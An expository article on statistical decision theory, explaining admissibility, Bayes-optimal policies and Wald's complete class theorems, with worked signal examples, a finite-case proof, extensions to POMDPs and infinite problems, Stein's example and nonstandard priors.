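# Complete class theorems and the Bayes-optimality of policies under partial observation

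## What do "admissible", "Bayes-optimal" and "complete class" mean?

Statistical decision theory is the mathematical study of rules for acting on incomplete information, such as an inspector's rule for accepting a shipment after examining a sample, or a thermostat's rule for switching on the heating when a noisy sensor gives a low reading. Some rules cannot be improved for one possible set of facts without doing worse for another. Complete class theorems show that, under certain conditions, every such rule minimises expected loss for some probability distribution over the unknown facts, or is a limit of rules that do. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, proved the first general complete class theorems in the late 1940s.

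### Policies and their risks

The *environment*, written θ, is whatever is unknown and fixed before the agent acts. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives an example in which θ is the unknown proportion of defective units in a manufactured lot. The agent receives an *observation* x, which has probability p(x | θ) in environment θ, and then takes an *action* a. In the example, the agent is an inspector, the observation is the result of testing a few units, and the actions are to accept or reject the lot.

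The *loss* L(θ, a) measures how bad it is to take action a in environment θ. Wald makes the loss from accepting a bad lot proportional to how far its defectives exceed a tolerable level, and the loss from rejecting a good lot proportional to how far they fall below that level. Some fields use a *payoff* instead, which is minus the loss.

A *policy*, or decision rule, is a function δ that assigns an action to every possible observation. A *randomised policy* assigns a probability distribution over actions instead, so δ(a | x) is the probability of taking action a after observing x. A deterministic policy is the special case in which, for each observation, one action has probability 1.

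The *risk* of a policy is its expected loss in one given environment:

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ Σₐ p(x | θ) δ(a | x) L(θ, a)

The average runs over the observations the agent might have received, with θ fixed. Each policy therefore has one risk for each environment. In Wald's general problem, the policy also determines what to observe next and when to stop, and the risk includes the expected cost of the observations.

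A small example makes the quantities concrete. The environment is either state 1 or state 2. There are two actions, and action 1 is right in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. A wrong action costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. Before acting, the agent sees a signal that names the true state 80% of the time, whichever state that is. With two possible signals and two actions, there are exactly four deterministic policies:

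| Policy | Risk in state 1 | Risk in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reverse the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An agent that randomises can also achieve risks between these pairs. Suppose it tosses a fair coin beforehand to choose between "always take action 1" and "follow the signal". Its risks are the averages of the two rows, (0.1, 0.6). The agent could instead take action 1 after signal 1 and toss the coin only after signal 2. It then errs with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in state 1 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 in state 2, so its risks are the same. Wald notes that, in general, choosing a whole policy at random is equivalent to using some policy that randomises after each observation.

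### Dominance and admissibility

A policy δ *dominates* a policy δ′ when

R(θ, δ) ≤ R(θ, δ′) for every θ, and R(θ, δ) < R(θ, δ′) for at least one θ.

Following the signal dominates reversing it, since following has a risk of 0.2 in both states and reversing has a risk of 0.8. Following the signal does not dominate "always take action 1", which has the lower risk in state 1. Two policies with the same risk in every environment are *equivalent*, and neither dominates the other.

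Some dominated policies are harder to spot. Wald considers an experimenter who draws nine values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must judge whether its unknown mean is below zero. One rule uses the sign of the sample average, and another uses the sign of the sample median. Both rules are sensible and use nine observations. Wald sets the loss to zero for either answer when the true mean is within a small zone around zero, so the two rules have equal risk there. The average has lower risk everywhere else, so the median rule is dominated. For example, if the true mean is 0.5 and lies outside that zone, Wald's formulas give an error probability of about 6.7% for the average and about 11% for the median.

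A policy is *admissible* if no policy in the class under consideration dominates it. Admissibility depends on the class because a larger class contains more policies that might dominate a given one. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, introduces randomised policies for this reason, since a mixture may dominate a policy that no deterministic policy dominates. Suppose the agent could read a second instrument instead of the first, and that this policy had risks of (0.15, 0.6). The coin-tossing policy, with risks of (0.1, 0.6), would dominate it, although none of the four policies in the table would.

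Admissibility is a weak requirement. The policy "always take action 1" ignores the evidence completely, yet it is admissible. To dominate it, another policy would have to match its risk of 0 in state 1. Both signals can occur in that state, so the other policy would have to take action 1 after either signal, which would make it the same policy. Rougier also warns that an admissible policy need not dominate an inadmissible one. Reversing the signal is inadmissible, but an agent that switched from it to "always take action 1" would raise its risk in state 2 from 0.8 to 1. The agent should adopt a policy that dominates its present one, and knowing that a policy is admissible is not enough to show that it does.

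### Priors and Bayes-optimal policies

Dominance leaves most pairs of policies unranked. One way to rank them all is to weight the environments. A *prior* π is a probability distribution over environments, held before any observation. The *Bayes risk* of a policy is its risk averaged over the prior:

r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ)

For a continuous range of environments, an integral replaces the sum. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* for the prior π if no policy in the class has a smaller Bayes risk. The term is only meaningful for a specified prior, loss and class of policies, because changing any of them can change which policy is optimal.

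In the signal example, if both states have probability 0.5, following the signal has Bayes risk 0.2, against 0.5 for either constant policy, and is Bayes-optimal. If state 1 instead has probability 0.9, following the signal still has Bayes risk 0.2, but "always take action 1" has Bayes risk 0.1.

It looks as though finding a Bayes-optimal policy requires a search through every function from observations to actions. Rougier's proof that it does not, for a finite set of actions, takes a few lines. By Bayes's theorem, the joint probability of x and θ is the probability of x times the *posterior* π(θ | x), the probability of θ given the observation. The Bayes risk of a deterministic policy is therefore

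r(π, δ) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_θ π(θ | x) L(θ, δ(x)).

Each observation contributes its own term, and the action chosen after one observation does not affect the terms for the others. So a policy is Bayes-optimal if, for each x, it chooses an action with the least expected loss under the posterior. Randomising cannot improve on this, because an average of expected losses is never below the smallest of them.

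With two environments and a loss of 1 for any error, the calculation reduces to comparing two ratios, a result Wald also derives. The agent takes action 2 if p(x | state 2) / p(x | state 1) is greater than π(state 1) / π(state 2), and action 1 if it is smaller. Signal 2 is four times as probable in state 2 as in state 1, so with even prior odds the agent takes action 2 when it sees signal 2. If the prior odds are nine to one in favor of state 1, a ratio of four is too small, and the agent takes action 1 whatever it sees.

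### Complete classes

A set C of policies is a *complete class* if every policy outside C is dominated by a policy in C. An agent therefore loses nothing by searching only within C. The set of all policies is trivially complete, so the goal is to find small complete classes.

Statisticians also use a slightly weaker notion. A set is *essentially complete* if, for every policy outside it, some policy inside has no higher risk in any environment. The two notions treat ties differently. Suppose again that the agent has a second instrument, now exactly as reliable as the first, and may read only one of them. Following either signal gives risks of (0.2, 0.2). A complete class must contain both policies, since no policy dominates either of them, but an essentially complete class needs only one.

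A complete class is *minimal* if no proper subset of it is complete. Among the four deterministic policies of the original example, the two constant policies and "follow the signal" form a minimal complete class. If randomised policies are also allowed, these three no longer form a complete class, because none of them dominates the coin-tossing policy with risks (0.1, 0.6).

If a minimal complete class exists, it is exactly the set of admissible policies. Wald first shows that every complete class contains every admissible policy, because any policy outside the class is dominated by a member of it, and nothing dominates an admissible policy. He then supposes that a minimal complete class C contains an inadmissible policy δ′, which some policy δ″ dominates. If δ″ is not in C, then some member of C dominates δ″ and, because dominance is transitive, also dominates δ′. Either way, another member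 of C dominates δ′. That member also dominates everything that δ′ dominates, so C would remain complete without δ′, which contradicts the assumption that C is minimal.

The admissible policies do not always form a complete class. For example, if there is a single environment and an infinite list of actions with losses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then for every policy there is a better one further down the list. No policy is admissible, and the empty set is not a complete class. Wald treats such cases, where losses approach a limit that no available decision attains, as exceptions to a rule that otherwise holds very generally.

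### Wald's search for a theory without priors

Before Wald, statistical theory dealt almost entirely with testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, usually from a sample of predetermined size. In 1939 he published a common framework for both problems. He did not set out to defend priors. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds all the main concepts of decision theory in the 1939 paper, including loss, risk and admissibility, though not always under those names.

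In *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, based on lectures at the University of Notre Dame in February 1941, Wald (1942) takes admissibility as the first principle for choosing a policy and thinks that hardly any argument could count against it. Since many policies are admissible, he needs a second principle. He grants that minimising a weighted average of the risk would be very reasonable if a probability distribution could express the statistician's prior confidence in each hypothesis. But he doubts that anyone can meaningfully construct such a distribution, so he defines "best" without one, as the policy with the smallest maximum risk over all environments. This is now called the *minimax* policy. In the signal example it is "follow the signal", whose risk is 0.2 in both states. Wald valued equal risk across states because the statistician can then state the exact risk without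 knowing the true state.

In 1945 Wald connected the theory to John von Neumann's work on two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician chooses a policy, and a fictitious opponent, "Nature", chooses the environment. Either player may randomise, and when Nature does, its probability distribution over environments has the mathematical form of a prior.

The idea of a complete class came from the statistician Erich Lehmann, who found the minimal complete class for one family of hypothesis tests. Wald soon proved general results. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) shows that, under weak conditions, the Bayes-optimal policies for all possible priors form an essentially complete class. He extended the theory to experiments with any number of stages in two further papers, of 1947 and 1949, and his 1950 book added the design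 of the experiment, including the choice of what to observe at each stage. In the book he still maintains that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and says he discusses Bayes-optimal policies mainly because of their part in the theorems. The minimax policy, though chosen to avoid priors, is also Bayes-optimal under fairly weak conditions, for a "least favourable" prior that makes the smallest attainable Bayes risk as large as possible. In the signal example, an even prior is least favourable.

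The complete class theorem involves priors even though the definition of admissibility contains no probabilities over environments and only compares risks one environment at a time. Ui (2023), in *Statistical Decision and Subjective Expected Utility*, counts the theorem among the earliest mathematical justifications of Bayesian decisions, though Wald favoured non-Bayesian statistics. The prior in the theorem is a set of weights on environments for which the policy has the lowest average risk, and it need not be anyone's opinion.

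### Hidden systems that respond to actions

Wald's experimenter can choose what to observe at each stage, but the distribution under study stays the same whatever the experimenter does. A controller is in a different position, because its actions alter the system that it observes. The standard model for this case is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has six components:

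- a set S of hidden states
- a set A of actions
- a set O of observations
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), for moving from state s to state s′ after action a
- observation probabilities Z(o | s′, a), for observing o when action a has led to state s′
- a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s

At time t the system is in state sₜ, which the agent does not see. The agent takes action aₜ and incurs the cost c(sₜ, aₜ). The system then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. A typical example is a machine whose bearing may be worn. The operator hears only the machine's noise. Running the machine wears the bearing further, while repairing it costs money but restores the bearing.

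A policy now has to provide for every stage. It assigns an action, or a distribution over actions, to each possible history hₜ = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Over N steps its risk is the expected total cost in a given environment:

R(θ, δ) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ, aₙ) | θ, δ ], with n = N − 1.

For problems without a fixed end, the cost at time t is often multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that the total stays finite. If the agent knows the transition and observation probabilities, θ is the initial state s₀; otherwise θ includes those probabilities too. Many textbooks include a probability distribution over s₀ in the definition of a POMDP, which we call a prior here. An agent with such a prior can condense its history into a probability distribution over the current hidden state, its *belief state*, but the definition of a policy does not require this.

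## Why is every admissible rule Bayes-optimal in a finite problem?

A decision problem is finite when it has finitely many environments, possible observations and actions. For an agent that observes once, acts once and may randomise, the finite complete class theorem makes two claims:

1. Every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for at least one prior.
2. The Bayes-optimal policies for all possible priors form a complete class.

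The finite case has its own literature, including *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951) by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz. It is also fairly general, because a digital computer has only finitely many states. Van Rooyen argues in *On Experiments* (2025) that finite sets can therefore represent or closely approximate most objects of interest in computer science.

### The proof

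The proof is geometric. If there are k environments, a policy has k risks, one in each environment, and these are the coordinates of a point in k-dimensional space. The *risk set* S is the set of these points for all available policies.

The first step is to show that S is *convex*, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the agent uses policy δ₁ with probability α and policy δ₂ otherwise. Its risk in each environment is then

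α R(θ, δ₁) + (1 − α) R(θ, δ₂),

and as α goes from 0 to 1 this point moves along the line from δ₂ to δ₁. If δ₁ and δ₂ themselves randomise, one random number is still enough. In the construction of Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, the agent draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses δ₁ if u is below α. It then rescales u, to u/α or (u − α)/(1 − α), and the result serves as the random draw for the chosen policy.

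With m actions and n possible observations, there are mⁿ deterministic policies, and every randomised policy is equivalent to a mixture of them. S is therefore the smallest convex set that contains the points for these deterministic policies. This makes it a *polytope*, the generalisation of a polygon to any number of dimensions.

Now take an admissible policy δ* with risk vector r. Let B be the set of points y that are better than r, meaning that yᵢ ≤ rᵢ in every coordinate and yᵢ < rᵢ in at least one, whether or not any policy achieves them. If S contained a point of B, the corresponding policy would dominate δ*. Since δ* is admissible, B and S have no point in common. B is also convex, because any weighted average of two points better than r is also better than r.

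For any two convex sets with no point in common, there is a hyperplane with one set on each side. In two dimensions a hyperplane is a line, and in three it is a plane. In algebraic terms, there are a number c and a vector w, not all of whose coordinates are zero, such that

w·y ≤ c for every y in B, and w·s ≥ c for every s in S,

where w·s stands for w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and is known as its *normal vector*. Since r belongs to S, w·r is at least c. But B contains points as close to r as one likes, so w·r is also at most c. It follows that w·r = c, and no point of S has a smaller value of w·s than r does.

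The coordinates of w will become the prior, so we must show that none of them is negative. If w₁ were negative, lowering the first coordinate of r by some amount t > 0 would give a point of B and raise w·r by t|w₁|, to a value above c. This would contradict the first inequality. The same argument applies to every other coordinate.

The last step is to divide w by the sum of its coordinates. The result, π, has no negative entries and sums to one, so it is a probability distribution over environments. The second inequality now reads

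Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ) ≥ Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ*) for every policy δ.

This is the definition of Bayes-optimality for the prior π, which proves the first claim.

For the second claim, suppose a policy is not Bayes-optimal for any prior. By the first claim, it is inadmissible. The points of S that are at least as good as this policy in every environment form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the smallest sum of risks. No policy dominates that point, since the point of a dominating policy would be in the same set and have a smaller sum. The point therefore belongs to an admissible policy, which dominates the original one and, by the first claim, is Bayes-optimal.

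The two claims depend on different conditions, as Chaganty (1986) shows in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*. With finitely many environments, the first holds for every convex risk set. Chaganty proves the second for risk sets that have a lower boundary and contain all of it. These conditions are not necessary, because the second claim also holds in one of Chaganty's examples where the set lacks a point of its lower boundary. The second claim fails for another of Chaganty's sets, which has no lower boundary. This set consists of the point (0, 0) and all points whose first risk is positive and whose second is zero or negative. The policy at (0, 0) is admissible and is optimal for a prior certain of state 1. For every other prior, the Bayes risk can fall without limit, so no optimal policy exists. The policy at (0, 0) is therefore the only Bayes-optimal one, and it does not dominate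 a policy with risks (1, −5). This cannot happen in a finite problem, because the risk set is a polytope, which is bounded and contains its boundary.

### Priors for the signal example

In the signal example, the risk set is a four-sided figure whose corners are the risks of the four deterministic policies, (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). Its admissible points lie on the two edges that face the origin, which run from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) and from (0.2, 0.2) to (1, 0).

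Let p be the prior probability of state 1. "Always take action 1" then has Bayes risk 1 − p, "always take action 2" has Bayes risk p, and following the signal has Bayes risk 0.2 whatever p is. Following the signal is therefore Bayes-optimal exactly when p and 1 − p are both at least 0.2, that is, when 0.2 ≤ p ≤ 0.8.

| Policy | Priors on state 1 for which it is Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
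| Any mixture of "always take action 1" and "follow the signal" | 0.8 only |
| Follow the signal | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Any mixture of "follow the signal" and "always take action 2" | 0.2 only |
| Always take action 2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Reverse the signal | none |

At a corner of the risk set, the separating line can pivot through a range of slopes without cutting into the set, and each slope corresponds to a different prior. At a point inside an edge, the line has to run along the edge, which leaves only one prior. The coin-tossing policy with risks (0.1, 0.6) lies inside an edge. At p = 0.8 its Bayes risk is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, the same as that of the two policies it mixes. The theorem provides a prior for which this policy is optimal, but an agent with that prior has no reason to prefer it to the other two.

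### What randomisation does

Without randomised policies, the theorem is false. Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* (2018), which presents the theorem as a foundation for Bayesian decision theory, gives an example. The example has two states, no observations and four actions, but three of the actions all dominate the fourth, so only those three matter. Their payoffs in the two states are (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2).

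Neither the first action nor the second dominates the third, because the first has a lower payoff in state 1 and the second has a lower payoff in state 2. The third would therefore be admissible if the agent had to choose a single action, but it is not Bayes-optimal for any prior. If state 1 has probability p, the first action has an expected payoff of 10 − 9p and the second has 1 + 9p. These add up to 11, so the larger is always at least 5.5, while the third action's payoff is only 2.

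Randomisation removes this discrepancy. Tossing a fair coin between the first two actions gives an expected payoff of 5.5 in each state, which dominates the third action. So does any mixture of the two that gives the first action a probability from 1/9 to 8/9. Three separate points do not form a convex set, and no straight line through the third point has the other two on one side and every better point on the other. Once the agent can mix the three actions, the risk set is a triangle, and the third point is not on the part of its boundary that contains the admissible rules.

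Rougier's proof implies that an agent with a prior gains nothing by flipping the coin. A weighted sum of risks reaches its minimum over a polytope at one or more corners, and every corner is a deterministic policy. In Demski's example, the agent takes the second action if p is above one half and the first if p is below it. At one half, both actions and all their mixtures are equally good. For every prior, one of the first two actions is better than the third, but which one depends on the prior. The mixture is better than the third action in both states, so an agent can reject the third action without a prior.

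### Is every Bayes-optimal policy admissible?

The proof above shows that every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The converse is false, because a prior may give some environments no weight, and a policy that is Bayes-optimal for that prior can do needlessly badly in them. But some accounts of the theorem, including Demski's, state that a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

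Suppose one action has losses (0, 1) in states 1 and 2, and another has losses (0, 2). Under a prior that puts all its probability on state 1, both have a Bayes risk of zero and so are Bayes-optimal, even though the first dominates the second.

The same thing can happen with observations. Suppose that signal 2 never occurs in state 1 and occurs 80% of the time in state 2. Following the signal has risks (0, 0.2), and always taking action 1 has risks (0, 1). An agent certain of state 1 assigns probability zero to signal 2, so its plan for that signal doesn't affect its expected loss. Always taking action 1 is therefore Bayes-optimal for this agent, although following the signal dominates that rule.

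If the prior gives every environment positive probability, a Bayes-optimal policy is always admissible. Suppose that δ′ dominated such a policy δ. The difference between their Bayes risks would be

r(π, δ) − r(π, δ′) = Σ_θ π(θ) [R(θ, δ) − R(θ, δ′)].

No term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so δ′ would have the smaller Bayes risk and δ would not be optimal.

A Bayes-optimal policy is also admissible if every other optimal policy for the same prior has the same risks. A policy that dominated it would have a Bayes risk at least as low, so it would also be optimal for that prior, but its risks would be different, which contradicts the condition. In the original signal example, "always take action 1" is the only optimal policy for a prior that puts all its probability on state 1, so it is admissible even though the prior includes a zero probability.

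### The exact result

The separation theorem does not rule out that an admissible policy is optimal only for priors with a zero entry, because it allows a hyperplane parallel to one of the axes. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border, 2016) gives a simple example where the only separating hyperplane is of this kind. The two sets are the upper and lower halves of the plane, each including a different half of the horizontal line between them. That line is the separating hyperplane, and the first coordinate of its normal vector is zero.

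Demski originally claimed that every admissible policy is optimal for some prior without zeros. A reader, jessicata, pointed out a gap in the proof. Demski accepted the objection but left open whether the claim still holds with finitely many actions.

The result appears in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a paper on welfare economics in which the coordinates are the utilities of different people instead of the payoffs in different environments. An allocation is *Pareto optimal* if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off, which is the same condition as admissibility. In any closed convex set, every point that is optimal for some strictly positive weights is admissible, and every admissible point is optimal for some weights that may include zeros. In a polytope, the admissible points are exactly those that are optimal for some strictly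 positive weights.

One proof starts from the theorem, published by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell in 1953, that every admissible point of a closed convex set is a limit of points that are optimal for strictly positive weights. In a polytope, the optimal points for any given weights form a *face*, which may be a corner, an edge or a flat side of higher dimension. As Che and colleagues note, a polytope has only finitely many faces, and each contains its own boundary. If a sequence of points on such faces converges, its limit therefore lies on one of them and is also optimal for strictly positive weights.

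In a finite problem, a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every environment positive probability. In the signal example, even "always take action 1" is optimal for some priors that don't assign probability 1 to any environment.

### An exception with infinitely many actions

jessicata's objection includes an example in which a zero is unavoidable. A forecaster states a probability f that an event will occur and incurs a squared-error loss of (1 − f)² if it occurs and f² if it does not. The two environments are "the event occurs" and "the event does not occur", and f can be any number from 0 to 1.

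The forecast f = 0 is admissible. It has no loss if the event does not occur, and any other forecast has a positive loss in that case. Now let q be the prior probability that the event occurs. The expected loss is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²,

which is smallest when f = q. The forecast 0 is therefore optimal only when q = 0, for a forecaster who is certain that the event will not occur.

The finite result fails here because the boundary of the risk set is a curve. As f approaches 0, the curve becomes parallel to an axis, and the only line that touches it at its end point corresponds to a prior that gives the event probability zero. Rounding the forecasts restores the result. If the forecaster can only state multiples of 0.01, the risk set is a polygon, and the forecast 0 has lower expected loss than 0.01 for every q below 0.005, so it is optimal for priors that give the event a small positive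 probability.

With finitely many environments and infinitely many actions, a sequence of priors can replace a single prior. Che and colleagues prove that a point of a closed convex set is admissible exactly when it remains optimal through a finite series of weighted optimisations, each restricted to the points that were optimal in the previous round. The first round's weights may include zeros, but the last round's must all be strictly positive. The number of rounds need not exceed the number of environments. In the case where signal 2 never occurs in state 1, both "always take action 1" and "follow the signal" are optimal under a first prior that puts all its weight on state 1. A second prior that gives state 2 some weight then eliminates "always take action 1".

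Statisticians had used a similar idea much earlier. *A Stepwise Bayesian Procedure* (Hsuan, 1979) shows that a stepwise method of this kind can produce every admissible estimation rule for finitely many environments and a strictly convex loss, such as squared error.

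## What remains of the theorem in infinite problems?

Many unknown quantities, such as a temperature or the mean of a distribution, can take infinitely many values. A policy's risks then form a function on the set Θ of all environments, not a list of k numbers. The risk set is still convex, but other steps of the finite proof can fail.

In an infinite-dimensional space, two disjoint convex sets cannot always be separated by a hyperplane. The usual separation theorem requires one of the sets to have an interior, meaning that it contains a small ball. Even if a separating hyperplane exists, it may not correspond to a prior. For example, some functions of a real number θ approach a limit as θ grows. Taking this limit resembles averaging over a prior, because it is linear and never gives a negative number for a non-negative function. But the limit does not depend on the function's values on any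 bounded interval, so a matching prior would have to give every bounded interval probability zero, which no ordinary probability distribution over the real numbers does.

### Compact sets of environments

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove a version of the theorem under three conditions:

- Θ is *compact*, which for a set of numbers or vectors means closed and bounded.
- The risk of every policy is a continuous function of θ.
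- The risk set is *closed from below*, meaning that it contains every point of its lower boundary.

Every admissible policy is then Bayes-optimal for some prior. The proof takes the distance between two risk functions to be the largest gap between them. Let r be the risk function of an admissible policy. A continuous function that is below r everywhere on a compact set is below it by some positive margin, so the set of such functions has an interior. A hyperplane therefore separates this set from the risk set. The hyperplane is defined by a continuous linear functional, which is a weighted integral by the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem. As in the finite proof, the weights cannot be negative, and dividing them by their total gives a prior.

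Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi call a class complete if it contains every admissible policy, which is weaker than the definition used here. Their conditions do not guarantee that Bayes-optimal policies dominate the others. For example, suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, there are no observations, and action n = 1, 2, 3, … has loss θⁿ + 1/n. Each action dominates the one before it, so no policy is admissible and none is Bayes-optimal for any prior. The risk set is closed from below only because it has no lower boundary.

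Wald used a further condition that rules this out. For every sequence of policies, there must be a subsequence and a policy whose risk in each environment is no higher than the lower limit of the risks along that subsequence. The example fails this condition because the losses approach 0 for θ < 1 and 1 for θ = 1, and no policy does that well. If Θ is a closed and bounded set of numbers and Wald's condition holds, the last part of the finite proof still works, with the sum of the risks replaced by their average under a prior that covers the whole of Θ. The Bayes-optimal policies therefore form a complete class.

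Continuity of the risk also matters. *On extended admissible procedures and their nonstandard Bayes risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives an example in which an agent tosses a coin once and estimates its probability of heads, with squared-error loss. The probability is greater than 0 and at most 1. The policy "always estimate 0" is admissible, because any other policy does worse for coins that almost never land heads. But it isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior, because the Bayes-optimal estimate is the posterior mean, which is always positive. Duanmu and Roy make Θ compact by labelling each coin with its probability of heads and giving the coin that always lands heads a second label, 0. The risk then jumps at 0, so the theorem doesn't apply.

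### Extended, limiting and generalised Bayes policies

Without compactness, even a common policy can fail to be Bayes-optimal. Suppose an agent observes a number x from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and estimates θ with squared-error loss. The policy of estimating θ by x has risk 1 for every θ. It is admissible but not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

It comes close, however. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance k², the Bayes-optimal estimate is k²x/(k² + 1), with Bayes risk k²/(k² + 1). The Bayes risk of the estimate x is higher by only 1/(k² + 1), which goes to zero as k grows. Statisticians have defined several larger classes that include such policies:

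- A policy is *extended Bayes* if, for every ε > 0, there is a prior for which its Bayes risk is within ε of the smallest possible. Wald's term was "Bayes in the wide sense".
- A policy is a *limit of Bayes policies* if there is a sequence of priors whose Bayes-optimal actions converge to the policy's action for almost every observation.
- A policy is *generalised Bayes* if it minimises the posterior expected loss computed from an *improper prior*, a set of weights on environments whose total is infinite.

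The estimate x belongs to all three classes. The improper prior gives equal weight to every real number, but Bayes's theorem still produces an ordinary posterior, a normal distribution centred on x.

Duanmu and Roy survey the conditions under which these classes are large enough to replace the Bayes-optimal policies. Lucien Le Cam extended Wald's results on limits in 1955, and Lawrence Brown later gave the version below.

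| Class | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Bayes (Wald) | The policies form a compact set, and no policy's risk exceeds the limiting risk of policies that approach it | Essentially complete |
| Limits of Bayes policies (Brown) | Every observation has positive probability density in every environment; the actions form a closed convex set of vectors; the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without limit | Contains every admissible policy |
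| Generalised Bayes (Berger and Srinivasan) | The observations follow an exponential family, such as the normal or Poisson distributions; the loss is continuous, strictly convex in the action and grows without limit | Contains every admissible policy |

These results hold under weaker conditions on Θ, but they guarantee less about each policy. An extended Bayes policy is only guaranteed to be *extended admissible*, meaning that no other policy improves on it by at least some fixed positive margin in every environment. A dominated policy can meet this condition. The class of limits of Bayes policies can also be complete without excluding any policy. Kudo's *Bayes class and Wald class* cites an example by T. Kusama in which every policy is such a limit.

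### Stein's example

A generalised Bayes policy can even be inadmissible. Charles Stein gave an example in 1956 that extends the normal problem to a vector θ of d unknown means. The agent observes a vector x with d independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The estimate x is generalised Bayes for the flat improper prior, and its risk is d for every θ.

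If d is 3 or more, the *James–Stein estimator* dominates it:

(1 − (d − 2)/|x|²) x

This policy usually shrinks the estimate towards zero, and shrinks it more when x is short. To find its risk, replace d − 2 by a constant a and expand the squared error. Integration by parts gives E[(x − θ)·x/|x|²] = (d − 2) E[1/|x|²], so the risk is

d − [2a(d − 2) − a²] E[1/|x|²].

The best choice is a = d − 2, which gives a risk of d − (d − 2)² E[1/|x|²], below d for every θ. At θ = 0 the expectation is 1/(d − 2), so the risk is exactly 2. With ten unknown means, the risk at θ = 0 falls from 10 to 2. Far from zero, the advantage is very small but never disappears. The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible, as Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi note. If |x|² is less than d − 2, it reverses the direction of x, and an estimator that returns zero in those cases dominates it.

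In a finite problem, a policy that is optimal for a prior without zeros is admissible, because a dominating policy would have a smaller Bayes risk. That argument fails here because the Bayes risk under the flat prior is infinite for both estimators.

*Blyth's method* shows why the number of dimensions matters. It uses a sequence of proper priors, here normal with variance K² in each coordinate. The Bayes risk of the estimate x exceeds the minimum by d/(K² + 1). If another policy dominated x, then by continuity it would improve on x by at least some fixed amount throughout a small ball of environments. This would lower the Bayes risk by at least that amount times the ball's prior probability, which shrinks like 1/Kᵈ as K grows. With d = 1, the reduction would exceed d/(K² + 1) for large K, which is impossible, so x is admissible. With d = 3, the ball's probability shrinks faster than d/(K²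 + 1), so there is no contradiction.

With d = 2, both quantities shrink like 1/K². Duanmu and Roy present the normal priors as sufficient in this case too, but the ratio of the two quantities stays roughly constant, so the proof needs other priors. Their conclusion that x is admissible for d = 2 is still correct. Brown proved in 1971 that x is admissible exactly when a random path in d dimensions, known as Brownian motion, is certain to keep returning close to its starting point, which happens only in one and two dimensions.

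### Priors with infinitesimal weights

Admissibility and Bayes-optimality coincide again if a prior can have infinitesimal weights. *Nonstandard analysis* extends the real numbers with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number, and with infinite numbers, such as the reciprocals of infinitesimals. Duanmu and Roy prove that a policy is extended admissible if and only if, for some prior with weights in this larger number system, the policy's Bayes risk is at most infinitesimally above that of every ordinary policy. The theorem does not require Θ to be compact or the risks to be continuous.

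*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) shows that a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal, among ordinary policies, for a prior that gives every ordinary environment a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal. The result assumes only that losses have a lower bound, risks are finite and the agent can mix policies. The proof applies the finite theorem, including its guarantee of a prior with no zero weights, to a set that contains every ordinary environment but has the same formal properties as a finite set.

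For the forecaster with squared-error loss, for example, the forecast 0 is admissible, but the only ordinary prior that makes it optimal gives the event probability zero. Now let the event have infinitesimal probability q. The expected loss of a forecast f is q − 2qf + f², which exceeds the loss of the forecast 0 by f(f − 2q). This difference is positive for every ordinary f above zero, so 0 is the best ordinary forecast. The infinitesimal forecast f = q would be better still, which is why the theorem compares the policy only with ordinary ones.

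Duanmu and colleagues insist that this is not a weakened notion of a prior, because the weights still add up to one, but such a prior need not describe beliefs anyone could hold. For the normal problem in one dimension, Duanmu and Roy use a normal prior whose standard deviation K is infinite. It gives every bounded interval infinitesimal probability, so an agent with this prior would be almost certain that θ lies outside any such interval, an opinion that ordinary betting odds cannot express. The general proof also shows that a suitable prior exists without constructing one.

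The theorem has been useful in proofs of admissibility. Duanmu and colleagues show that a nonstandard version of Blyth's method can, in principle, prove that any admissible policy is admissible. They apply the method to the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines two samples with a common mean by giving more weight to the one with the smaller estimated variance. They prove that the estimator is admissible within a class of unbiased estimators, but whether it is admissible among all estimators is still open.

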